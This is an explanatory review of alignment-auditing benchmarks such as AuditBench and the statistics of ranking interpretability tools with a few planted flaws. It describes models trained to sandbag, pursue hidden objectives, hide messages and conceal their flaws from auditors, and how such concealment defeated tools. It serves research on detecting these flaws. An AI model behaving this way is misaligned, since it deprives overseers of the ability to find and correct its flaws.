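# How many test cases an interpretability benchmark needs to rank methods reliably

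## Planted flaws, auditing tools and what a reliable ranking means

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, often by examining the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. In the related field of alignment auditing, an auditor examines a model for unwanted behaviour that its developers may not know about. Both fields have produced many tools. Sparse autoencoders, for example, split a model's internal activity into features, each with a short description that an auditor can read. Prefilling is a much cruder tool, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply and sees how the model continues. To find out which tools work, researchers have built benchmarks in which they deliberately train a flaw into a model, give the model to a person or an AI agent who does not know what the flaw is, and count how often each tool helps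 to find it.

Planting a flaw takes work, so these benchmarks contain only a handful to a dozen or so. How many flaws a benchmark needs to rank the tools reliably is a statistical question, and psychologists were arguing over a version of it fifty years ago.

### Why tools are hard to score

Explanations of a model's behaviour are hard to grade because the correct explanation is usually unknown. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. In one of its cases, Gemma-3-27B read a script with a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and ran the prompt again, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the parameter names had probably misled the model. Even with experiments like this, Karvonen and colleagues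 do not treat their explanations as ground truth, because many are likely to be partly wrong or to miss a cause.

Researchers can get around this problem by planting a flaw, so that they know the right answer. They choose a behaviour, such as inventing citations, train a model to do it, and often train the model to hide it as well. They call the resulting contest an auditing game, and they score a tool by its uplift, meaning how much better the investigator does with the tool than without it. Auditing games can only test tools on flaws that somebody thought of planting.

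### Three tools and five flaws

A target model is a model with one planted flaw. The investigator is the person or AI agent who looks for the flaw, and a tool is the method being compared. A run is one complete attempt by an investigator, with one tool on one target model. The success rate is the share of runs in which the investigator names the flaw correctly. Each target model counts as one test case, but several can share a flaw. For example, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56 target models but only 14 different flaws.

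Suppose a laboratory plants one flaw in each of five target models and has an AI investigator make ten runs on each model with each of three tools. The numbers below are invented and show how many of the ten runs succeeded with each tool on each model.

| Planted flaw | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Invents citations | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Promotes itself | 6 | 5 | 5 |
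| Cheats on coding tests | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Favours one country | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Success rate, all five flaws | 54% | 60% | 40% |
| Success rate without the coding flaw | 65% | 50% | 40% |

Tool B wins, but only because of the coding flaw. Tool A does better on the other four flaws, and it would have won by 15 points if the laboratory had not planted the coding flaw, even though neither tool would have changed.

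More runs would not help with this. After a hundred runs per cell, the laboratory would be very confident that tool B excels on the coding flaw and that tool A is nearly useless there, but it still would not know whether the next flaw it planted would resemble the coding flaw or the other four.

Tool B's success on the coding flaw is real, and leaving that flaw out could fairly be called a distortion. An auditor who worries mainly about cheating on code should choose B. But whether B is the better tool in general depends here on which flaws happened to be included in the test.

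### Four claims

People draw conclusions of very different strength from a table like this one:

1. Tool A beats no tool at all.
2. Tool A beats tool B.
3. Tool A is the best of all the tools in the comparison.
4. The whole order, from best to worst, is right.

Each claim usually needs more evidence than the one before it. To show that a tool beats no tool, the laboratory adds runs in which the investigator can only chat with the target model. This is a single comparison, and the gap should be wide if the tool is any good. Two tools that both help will usually have success rates closer to each other than to this baseline, and a narrower gap takes more data to establish. In AuditBench, the best tool's success rate was about 22 points above the baseline but only about 5 above the runner-up.

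Calling one of ten tools the best requires nine correct comparisons, one with each rival, including the closest. The tool with the highest of ten noisy scores also tends to have been partly lucky. Getting the whole order right is harder still, because ten tools form 45 pairs and a single swapped pair makes the order wrong. Some of those pairs are in the middle of the ranking, where the tools may hardly differ.

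One benchmark can therefore be big enough for some of these claims and far too small for others. Even in the invented table, some parts of the ranking look more stable than others. Tool B does at least as well as tool C on every flaw, so B stays above C whichever flaw the laboratory drops. B does worse than A on at least one flaw, so its place above A may depend on which flaws are included.

### Standard error, confidence interval and power

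The standard error is one of three standard ways to express how far a result deserves trust. It is the typical distance by which a result would move if somebody repeated the whole experiment. In the table, tool B leads tool A by 6 points. With ten runs per cell, chance has a large effect on the scores, because the investigator might try a lucky question in one run and miss it in the next. If the laboratory repeated all its runs on the same five target models, B's lead would typically shift by about 9 points, so the standard error is larger than the lead.

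A 95% confidence interval turns this into a range around the result, usually extending about two standard errors to either side. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. For B's lead over A on these five flaws, the interval runs from roughly 12 points in A's favour to 24 points in B's. Zero is well inside that range, so the runs don't show which tool is better, even on these five flaws.

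An experiment's power is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists, where "detect" means that the confidence interval excludes zero. Researchers planning an experiment commonly aim for 80%. If the success rates in the table were the true ones, an experiment with ten runs per cell would detect B's 6-point lead on these five flaws about 10% of the time, and one with a hundred runs per cell slightly under 60% of the time. If an experiment with power that low finds no difference, that is very weak evidence that none exists.

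By the same reasoning, every benchmark has a noise floor, below which a real difference cannot be told from noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examined benchmarks in which an AI judge grades chat answers and found that the median published improvement was smaller than the noise floor of every benchmark in the study.

### These flaws, or new flaws of the same kind

The standard error describes how far a result would move if the laboratory repeated its experiment, but the definition doesn't specify what to repeat. The laboratory could run the investigator again on the same five target models, or it could plant five new flaws of the same general kind and start over.

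The choice matters a great deal for the invented table. With the same five flaws, the standard error of B's lead is about 9 points. With new flaws it is about 21, because the lead varies from flaw to flaw, from 20 points in A's favour to 90 in B's. The 95% interval then runs from about 53 points in A's favour to about 65 in B's. (Five values, one of them an outlier, give only a rough estimate of this interval, but it is certainly very wide.) Suppose the laboratory made a hundred runs per cell and got the same success rates. For the same five flaws, the standard error would fall below 3 points and the interval would shrink to about 1 to 11 points in B's favour, enough to establish B's lead. For new flaws, the standard error would still be about 21 points. The laboratory could truthfully report that B beats A on its benchmark, but it would have almost no idea which would do better on the next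 flaw.

In statistical terms, the first calculation treats the flaws as fixed and the second treats them as a sample, or as random. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks in general. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST estimated both for 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

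Auditors usually want the claim about new flaws, because they will use the tool on the next model, whose flaws nobody has listed. The people who planted a benchmark's flaws already know what they are, so nobody needs a tool to find them. The narrower claim, which covers only the benchmark's own flaws, can still be useful, for example when a developer keeps a closed list of known faults and wants to know which tool catches them. That list is the whole population, so there is nothing to generalize to.

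The first well-known statement of the problem came from psychology, in Herbert Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Psychologists who studied language would show people a set of words and then generalize to the whole language. Their statistics accounted for the chance that other people would have responded differently, but not for the chance that other words would have given a different result. Clark later described the resulting claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated", in a summary of the paper on a web page headed *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*.

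Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the mistake with two titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Nearly every researcher would prefer the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first. They also quote the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, who complained before Clark did that many studies of language would have little point if their conclusions applied only to the materials in the experiment.

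Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), measured the harm this mistake does by simulating experiments with no real effect and counting how often the usual tests gave a false positive. In extreme cases, the false positive rate was at least ten times what it should have been. Westfall and colleagues also used simulations to compare the usual analysis with one that allowed for variation between stimuli. When that variation was moderate, allowing for it reduced the apparent strength of the effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The second arrangement resembles a benchmark with many runs and few flaws.

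These figures do not apply directly to auditing tools. In the noun and verb experiment, each condition has its own words, so an unusually striking noun counts directly in favour of nouns. An auditing benchmark normally tests every tool on the same flaws, so a flaw that is hard for all of them lowers every score without favouring any tool. The ranking can still be distorted by a flaw that suits one tool and defeats another, as the coding flaw does in the invented table. If the tools differed from each other by the same amount on every flaw, a few flaws would be enough to rank them. We can only learn how much those differences vary from flaw to flaw by running experiments on such tools.

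This fallacy has already appeared in AI evaluation. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark contains 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, made by changing names and numbers. The GSM-Symbolic paper reported that 25 language models did worse on the variants and concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of those models with an analysis that accounted for which original problem each variant came from, and only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have been affected, but 5,000 questions derived from 100 problems can provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent questions. The same problem arises when target models share a flaw.

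The narrower claim always looks more precise, so a report that leaves the choice unstated will tend to overstate its results. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, quantifies the difference. It measures reliability with the generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. For one design with three AI raters, the coefficient rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if those three are the only raters of interest. The higher figure is valid only for a claim about those three, and the tutorial advises that reports state which claim they make.

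Even the broader claim covers only new flaws of the same kind. *Validity*, a chapter in an online textbook from Stanford, separates two inferences that people tend to conflate: one from a benchmark's items to similar items, and another from there to the property the benchmark is supposed to measure. Larger samples help only with the first. For auditing tools, the second inference is from planted flaws to flaws that arise by themselves, and there is some reason to doubt it. Karvonen and colleagues tested three interpretability tools on naturally occurring behaviour after the tools had helped investigators in earlier auditing games. None of the three gave any uplift, which planting more flaws by the same methods would not have revealed. The task was also different, since the AI agent had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, so the result can't be attributed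 to the change from planted flaws alone.

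## What experiments with planted flaws have found, and how many flaws they used

Researchers have compared interpretability and auditing tools using as few as one planted flaw and, for language models, at most 14. Some of these experiments aimed to rank tools. Others tested only whether an investigator could find a well-hidden flaw at all, and a single flaw may be enough for that.

### From twelve trojans to a single hidden objective

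*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early benchmark of this kind, with 12 trojans planted in an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears. Four of the triggers were small patches, four were styles of picture and four were ordinary objects. Casper and colleagues first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. These tools often failed to pick out the trigger even when given pictures that contained it, and a real auditor would probably not have such pictures. They then tested seven tools that generate pictures of whatever the classifier responds to, by asking people to identify the triggers from those pictures. They also added two variants of the best tool.

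*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a related contest. One team trains two classifiers that perform almost identically on harmless data, but gives only one of them a hidden harmful behaviour. The other team has to identify that classifier. Using methods based on adversarial attacks, which search for changes to a picture that fool the classifier, the second team chose correctly every time, although it had hints. Few of the methods carried over to language models, where the team again needed hints about what to look for.

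The best-known auditing game with a language model had one test case. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. This suggests that access helps, but the teams also had different members, and each successful team could use several tools at once. The game showed that people can uncover a carefully hidden objective, but it couldn't rank the tools they used.

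Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later tested an introspection adapter on an open replica of that model. The adapter is a small add-on, trained on many models with known behaviours, that makes a model describe what it has learned. The replica had 52 habits, each exploiting an error in the reward models. Its answers to 100 questions acknowledged 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but never stated the objective behind them. Because all the habits serve one objective in one model, a tool that uncovers some of them is probably more likely than usual to uncover others, so they should not be counted as 52 test cases.

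A later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), used more models but only one kind of flaw: sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. In each of two games, one team received five models, two sandbagging and three harmless. The team had up to 280 person-hours in all, and in the final game it could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models and one team are too few to support statistical guarantees.

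Human games are hard to enlarge because skilled investigators are scarce, and they can't play again once they know the answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used small language models as investigators instead, and could therefore run thousands of trials. They built three families of secret-keeping models:

- "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word but never say it.
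- A "side constraint" model obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction is.
- "User gender" models tailor their advice to a man or a woman while denying that they know which.

The three words, two genders and one encoded instruction make six target models. Cywiński and colleagues compared eight methods on them. Three were special ways of prompting, four read or disturbed the model's internal activity, and one made its replies more random. The test sets held 1,000 prompts with replies for the word and gender families and 1,600 for the encoded instruction.

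When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the two best methods, prefilling and user persona sampling, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and instruction families. In user persona sampling, the target model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. The gender question has only two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time. Almost nothing worked well on the taboo words. Since prefilling did very well on two kinds of secret and badly on the third, even thousands of trials give little idea of how it would do on a fourth.

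### AuditBench: fourteen flaws, four training recipes

AuditBench combines a repeatable AI investigator with a wider range of flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 unwanted behaviours and planted each in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, using a different training recipe for each copy. That gives 56 target models. Some flaws, such as flattery, show in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain settings. For example, one model favours Russia's geopolitical interests only in discussions of policy, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the task appears to be producing training data.

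Each recipe combines one of two ways of planting the flaw with one of two ways of hiding it. To plant the flaw, Sheshadri and colleagues used either transcripts or documents. The transcripts were 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The documents were 40,000 invented texts describing how a fictional model called PRISM-4 behaves, and the target model plays the part of PRISM-4.

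The second step used one AI to coax a model with the flaw into confessing and another to rewrite the confessions so that they did not reveal the flaw. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the target model to imitate the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, and produces models that confess less often.

The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In every run it can chat with the target model and set the target's standing instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it must submit ten guesses about the flaw, and a language model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues made 16 runs for each configuration on each target model, or 896 runs per configuration and 11,648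 in total.

This way of scoring is generous. An investigator can use one of ten guesses on a vague favourite such as "flatters the user" without penalty. Because every target model has a flaw, investigators also aren't penalised for a tendency to see flaws that aren't there. The sandbagging game did include harmless models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests an AI auditor on 14 of the AuditBench models, but warns it that the model may have no hidden behaviour and requires it to commit to one answer.

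The overall success rates below come from the revised AuditBench paper. (In the version that Sheshadri and colleagues announced in March 2026, before they retrained some of the target models, the rate with no added tool was about 37%.)

| Added tool | Success rate, all 56 target models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
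| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside any conversation. "Scaffolded" means that another language model writes up to 100 varied inputs for the tool and gives all the results to the investigator. The same three techniques gave no benefit without scaffolding, partly because the investigator hardly used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, it never called the tool. AuditBench therefore ranks combinations of a tool and a particular investigator, and a more capable investigator might benefit more from the unscaffolded versions.

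Honesty steering, which shifts the target model's internal activity in a direction that separates honest from dishonest replies, made the investigator considerably worse. The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour that nobody had trained into them, and the investigator then looked into those admissions. The other interpretability tools were sparse autoencoders, a second kind of steering, the logit lens (which reads off the model's likely next words partway through its computation) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's internal activity). None of them matched the three scaffolded tools overall.

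### Differences between recipes and between flaws

Scaffolded text completion, the winning tool, ranked first because of its results on half of the benchmark, the models that learned their flaws from documents. On those models it reached 86.6% with SFT hiding and 82.6% with KTO hiding. Since each recipe has 14 models, the tool's average on the transcript-trained half must be about 31%. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits document-trained models because it has them continue text in the same form as their training material. If they had planted every flaw with transcripts, the gap at the top of the table would be very different.

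The hardest recipe combines transcripts with KTO. On those models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and the best tool beat no tool by only 2.1 points. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for documents with SFT. The five interpretability tools averaged 46.9% on models trained on documents with SFT, where using no tool scored 40.2%. On the KTO models, they averaged between 3 and 4 points below no tool, whether the flaw was planted with transcripts or documents. Nobody knows which recipe, if any, resembles the way flaws arise in ordinary training, so it is hard to say which of these rankings an auditor should care about.

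Tools also differ in which flaws they help with. Petri is an auditing program that puts a model through many scripted scenarios, and in AuditBench the investigator could read the resulting transcripts. Across all 14 flaws, the investigator did 4.6 points worse with Petri than with no tool. But with Petri it found a habit of deferring to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 without, a gain of about 38 points. It found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without a tool but in only 37 of 64 with Petri, a drop of 36 points. These two flaws are measured examples of what the coding flaw illustrated in the previous section's invented table.

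A swing of that size on one flaw moves the overall rate by about 2.7 points, since each flaw contributes a fourteenth of the total. That is more than the 1.6 points between scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded prefilling. The difference between tools is easy to explain for one flaw, contextual optimism, which makes the model give nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everybody else. The investigator rarely found it without a tool, and no interpretability tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the target models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the flaw. The investigator then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one target model and 14 of 16 on another. Those two models alone account for about 3 points of the tool's overall success rate.

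### Twelve models that also served for tuning

Most tools have settings to choose, such as how strongly to steer a model. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 target models for choosing these settings. The 12 carry six of the flaws, each planted once with transcripts and once with documents, all with SFT hiding. To save money, they judged the settings by quick tests of each tool's output instead of running the full investigator.

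The 12 models used for tuning also appear to count towards the final scores, so those scores may favour tools whose settings suit these models. Deference to users and concern for animals are both among the six tuning flaws, and the results for each cover 64 runs, 16 on each of four target models. Those four must include the two models with that flaw that were used for tuning. A well-known example from the paper has the same problem. On a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the flaw in 1 of 16 runs with no tool and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. This model was among the 12 used to choose the autoencoder's filter.

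The paper gives no ranking without the tuning models, but those models cannot account for all of scaffolded text completion's lead over using no tool, which is 22.5 points across 56 models. Even if the tool had scored 100% on the 12 tuning models and using no tool had scored 0%, the tool would still be slightly ahead on the other 44.

Text completion's lead of 4.8 points over scaffolded user sampling is less secure. It would vanish on the remaining 44 models if text completion had been about 22 points ahead on the 12 tuning models. The gap between user sampling and prefilling would vanish if whichever method leads had been about 7.5 points ahead on those 12. A stricter check would drop all 24 models with one of the six tuning flaws, because a setting that suits a flaw under one recipe may suit it under another. This would leave eight flaws across 32 models, and text completion's lead over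 user sampling would vanish on them if it had averaged about 11 points on the 24 dropped models.

These calculations show only what is possible. There is some reason to doubt that tuning decided the order at the top, since most of the settings that Sheshadri and colleagues describe choosing on the 12 models were for interpretability tools, namely steering strength and the filters for sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. If tuning raised any scores, it was probably those of these tools, and other tools still outperformed them. The paper also plots the result of every tool on every target model, so a reader could redo the ranking without the 12.

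### New tools on the same fourteen flaws

AuditBench's target models are public, and other researchers have begun testing new tools on them. Shenoy and colleagues gave the AuditBench investigator introspection adapters and kept the rest of the procedure the same, with 16 runs on each of the 56 target models. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapters, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal activity. The revised AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best tool, which would reduce the adapters' lead to one point, but the 59% and 58.0% figures probably come from different versions of the target models, so the difference between them is not a reliable comparison.

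The adapter's score may also be slightly too high. Shenoy and colleagues tried several mixtures of training models and used the one that performed best overall, except for the sandbagging models, where they switched to one that did better. If the AuditBench results influenced the choice, the benchmark was used for tuning a second time. The adapters also tend to report behaviours that a model doesn't have, and the test penalizes this only lightly because every model has a flaw and the investigator gets ten guesses.

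Several new tools do well mainly on the document-trained half. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces two methods that compare a target model with a reference model. One of them isolates the strongest direction in which training changed the model's weights. It did substantially better than earlier tools on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones.

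Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested an improved form of honesty steering on only the document-trained half of AuditBench's models. It intervenes only at the points in a reply where the model's internal activity looks dishonest. With it, the investigator found the flaw in roughly 80% to 90% of runs, compared with about 40% for AuditBench's original honesty tool on the same kind of target. Honesty steering had hurt the investigator's performance in the main comparison, so this improvement suggests that a low rank in AuditBench may reflect one implementation of an idea rather than the idea itself. However, scaffolded text completion had already reached more than 80% on these models, which are the easier half.

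Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a smaller part of AuditBench. In their method, the auditor trains the target model on examples of a suspected behaviour but lets the training change only a small fraction of the adjustable weights. If the behaviour is already hidden in the model, the model should learn it faster than a comparison model does. They first tested the method on five flaws of their own, each with a matching harmless model. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 replies per model for each attack, had failed to tell the flawed models from the harmless ones, but the new method separated all five pairs.

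For AuditBench, Kane and colleagues used the versions of the target models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. They screened 13 of these with a preregistered test of whether each model showed its flaw clearly, and only seven passed. A benchmark can therefore have fewer usable flaws than it nominally contains, at least when researchers move it to another base model or set a stricter standard.

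The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen model. Kane and colleagues repeated each training five times and reported 95% confidence intervals, which is more than most experiments in this area do. The intervals reflect chance variation between repeated trainings on the same flaw, but not the variation that would come from choosing different flaws. Seven successes out of seven are good evidence that the method often works, but a method that worked on only 65% of such flaws would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all seven. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with other tools in a realistic audit, so the result does not show how it ranks against them.

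All these AuditBench results use the same 14 behaviours. Each new paper adds a tool, and sometimes thousands of runs, but no new flaws. If these behaviours favour a certain type of tool, every later comparison will share that bias. As researchers learn which behaviours are on the list and which tools find them, they will also find it harder to design new tools without being influenced by that knowledge.

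### What a planted flaw costs

Other interpretability benchmarks have far more test cases because each case takes little work to create. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts inside language models. Adding another concept required a description and a batch of example texts, which a language model can write, but no newly trained model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) did train a model for each case, but the models were small and each carries out a simple known program. A tool passes if it finds the parts of the model that carry out that program.

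Neither benchmark requires an investigator, since the tool's output can be scored directly. This saves a great deal of money but leaves out much of what makes auditing difficult. In AxBench, the tool receives examples of the concept it has to find, whereas an auditor starts without knowing what is wrong. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often surfaced good evidence of a flaw when tested alone, but the investigator then failed to use it. In one case, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of programming problems in a model that cheats on coding tests. The investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and never identified the cheating.

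For each AuditBench flaw, the researchers needed 6,000 conversations, 40,000 documents, and a set of confessions and rewritten replies. They then trained four large models, checked in 50 scenarios that each one showed the behaviour, and ran the investigator 832 times (16 runs in each of 13 configurations on each of the four models). Language models did nearly all the writing, so computing and checking the results took most of the resources. The checking is hard to skip, because a tool cannot find a flaw that the model does not show.

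Planting flaws can take fewer resources. To train their adapters, Shenoy and colleagues prepared 682 models with known behaviours in eight categories, about 12 times the number of target models in AuditBench. The behaviours include odd habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, as well as harmful role-play and hidden triggers. Most of these models would make poor test cases for auditing. They did not receive the kind of training against confession used in AuditBench, and in one category some never showed their behaviour in tests. Shenoy and colleagues kept the models that never showed their behaviour because removing them made no significant difference to the adapters. In a benchmark, such models would be impossible cases that lower every tool's score without helping to rank the tools.

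Even so, judging by the 682 models, the small number of flaws in current benchmarks seems to be partly a choice. Sheshadri and colleagues could have planted 56 different flaws, using one recipe for each, with the same number of target models. That design would have covered far more behaviours but made the large differences between recipes much harder to see, because each flaw would have appeared under only one recipe.

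The table below gives the size of the main experiments. It lists distinct flaws separately from target models. For later tests on AuditBench, it counts only the tools that the new paper introduced.

| Experiment | Distinct flaws | Target models | Tools compared | Investigators and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | 12 trojans | 1 image classifier | 16 highlighting, 9 picture-generating | People shown the generated pictures |
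| Marks and colleagues | 1 hidden objective | 1 | No fixed set | 4 human teams, one attempt each |
| Cywiński and colleagues | 3 kinds of secret | 6 | 8 | Small language models, test sets of 1,000 to 1,600 replies |
| Taylor and colleagues | 1 (sandbagging) | 4, plus 6 harmless models | No fixed set | 1 human team, two games |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (AuditBench) | 14 | 56 | 12, plus no tool | 1 AI agent, 16 runs per tool and model |
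| Shenoy and colleagues, on AuditBench | 14 | 56 | 1 new | The same AI agent, 16 runs per model |
| Herbster and colleagues, on AuditBench | 14 | 28 | 2 new | AI agent |
| Kane and colleagues, on AuditBench | 7 | 7 | 1 new | No investigator, 5 training repetitions |

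## What happened to the results when flaws were planted again or in another way

The later AuditBench papers all reuse the same 14 flaws, so they can't show how the tools would rank if somebody planted the flaws again. Some evidence comes from AuditBench itself, because Sheshadri and colleagues found an error, retrained half of their target models and repeated every experiment. Two other groups planted a few flaws in many different ways. Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviour that models had learned in ordinary training instead of on planted flaws.

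### Two versions of AuditBench

After the first version of the AuditBench paper appeared in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that a data error had affected the target models trained to hide their flaws with KTO, a method that uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. They retrained those models, half of the 56, and reran all the experiments. The retraining probably did not plant the flaws again, because the flaw and its concealment are separate add-ons to the model, and the researchers keep the first frozen while they train the second.

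The main conclusions survived. In both versions the scaffolded tools had the highest success rates, document-trained models were easier to audit than transcript-trained ones, and KTO hid flaws better than SFT. On the hardest recipe, extra tools often made the investigator do worse than no tool. Petri's transcripts helped with some flaws and distracted the investigator from others. Individual numbers moved more:

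| Result | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| No added tool, all 56 target models | about 37% | 35.5% |
| No added tool, anti-regulation model | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Sparse autoencoder, anti-regulation model | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracles, anti-regulation model | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Scaffolded user sampling, two contextual-optimism models | 31 of 32 | 29 of 32 |

The best tool's overall success rate probably also rose, from about 53% to 58.0%. The 53% is the figure Shenoy and colleagues gave for the strongest existing tool when they tested their adapters. The best tool's lead over using no tool would then have grown from about 16 points to 22.5.

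The error did not affect the anti-regulation model. This model learned its scepticism of AI regulation from documents and was trained with SFT to hide it, so the investigator should have faced the same target both times. Using the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 3 of 16 runs the first time and 8 of 16 the second. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur about 13.5% of the time even if the true success rate had not changed, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

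The same test weakens the first version's claim that the sparse autoencoder made the difference on this model. If the tool had no effect, a gap as large as 3 successes against 0 would still occur about 23% of the time, and one as large as the revised 8 against 1 about 1.5% of the time. Even the 1.5% figure overstates the evidence for the tool, because the researchers picked this example from 672 combinations of a tool and a target model, and a few of those are likely to look impressive by luck. Overall, the revised paper finds that sparse autoencoders bring little benefit on any type of target model.

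The jump could be due to chance, but it could also be due to a change in the investigator's instructions. The first version told it to explore widely and try all its tools. The revised version sets out a method of keeping several hypotheses open, testing each by changing one detail of the prompt at a time, and describing each suspected flaw as narrowly as the evidence allows. It also encourages the investigator to finish with close to the permitted number of guesses.

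These changes could help some tools more than others. On the anti-regulation model, the sparse autoencoder surfaces features about AI governance and regulation. An investigator who has that lead and is told to test neighbouring topics one by one has a good chance of identifying the flaw. Without the lead, the investigator has much less to test. Activation oracles had already scored 14 out of 16, so they had little room to improve. The results fit this explanation, but they could also be due to chance.

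The new instructions may have worsened the results for other tools. They tell the investigator not to spend turns on a tool just because it exists, which may partly explain why it so often ignored unscaffolded text completion. Even under the old instructions, it typically used unscaffolded user sampling only five to ten times before returning to ordinary questions. A single sentence in the instructions might change how useful a tool appears.

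Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the old and new instructions side by side on the 28 models that the error did not affect. The existing comparison gives good reason to trust the large gap between the scaffolded tools and no tool, because the gap remained after new concealment training, new instructions and a full set of new runs. It gives much less reason to trust any result for one tool on one target model, where a change of five runs in 16 may be due to chance.

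### Three flaws planted in seven ways

The AuditBench revision changed two things at once and was not designed to measure the effect of either. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training recipe matters. ("Model organism" is another name for a target model.) They used seven recipes to plant each of three harmless flaws in two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The flaws were belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

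Two recipes used transcripts, two used documents, and two used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour one reply in each pair it is shown. One version of each method mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text. For the seventh recipe, Szablewski and colleagues rewrote or extended part of the data from an existing DPO stage in OLMo's development, so that the model would pick up the flaw along with everything else, without a separate training stage. This integrated recipe is the closest of the seven to how a flaw might arise by accident.

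A flaw that appears more often is easier to find, whichever recipe was used to plant it. AuditBench did not control for this, so its differences between recipes may partly reflect how strongly each model shows its flaw. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a flaw appeared about as often as the integrated version, within 6 percentage points, on prompts that should trigger it. They also gave ordinary replies from each model to an AI investigator to check that the flaw was not obvious. They left the document-trained submarine models on OLMo out of the main results because those models failed this check.

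They then tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens resembles the logit lens but corrects for differences between layers in how the model represents information. They also tried sparse autoencoders but got little usable signal from them.

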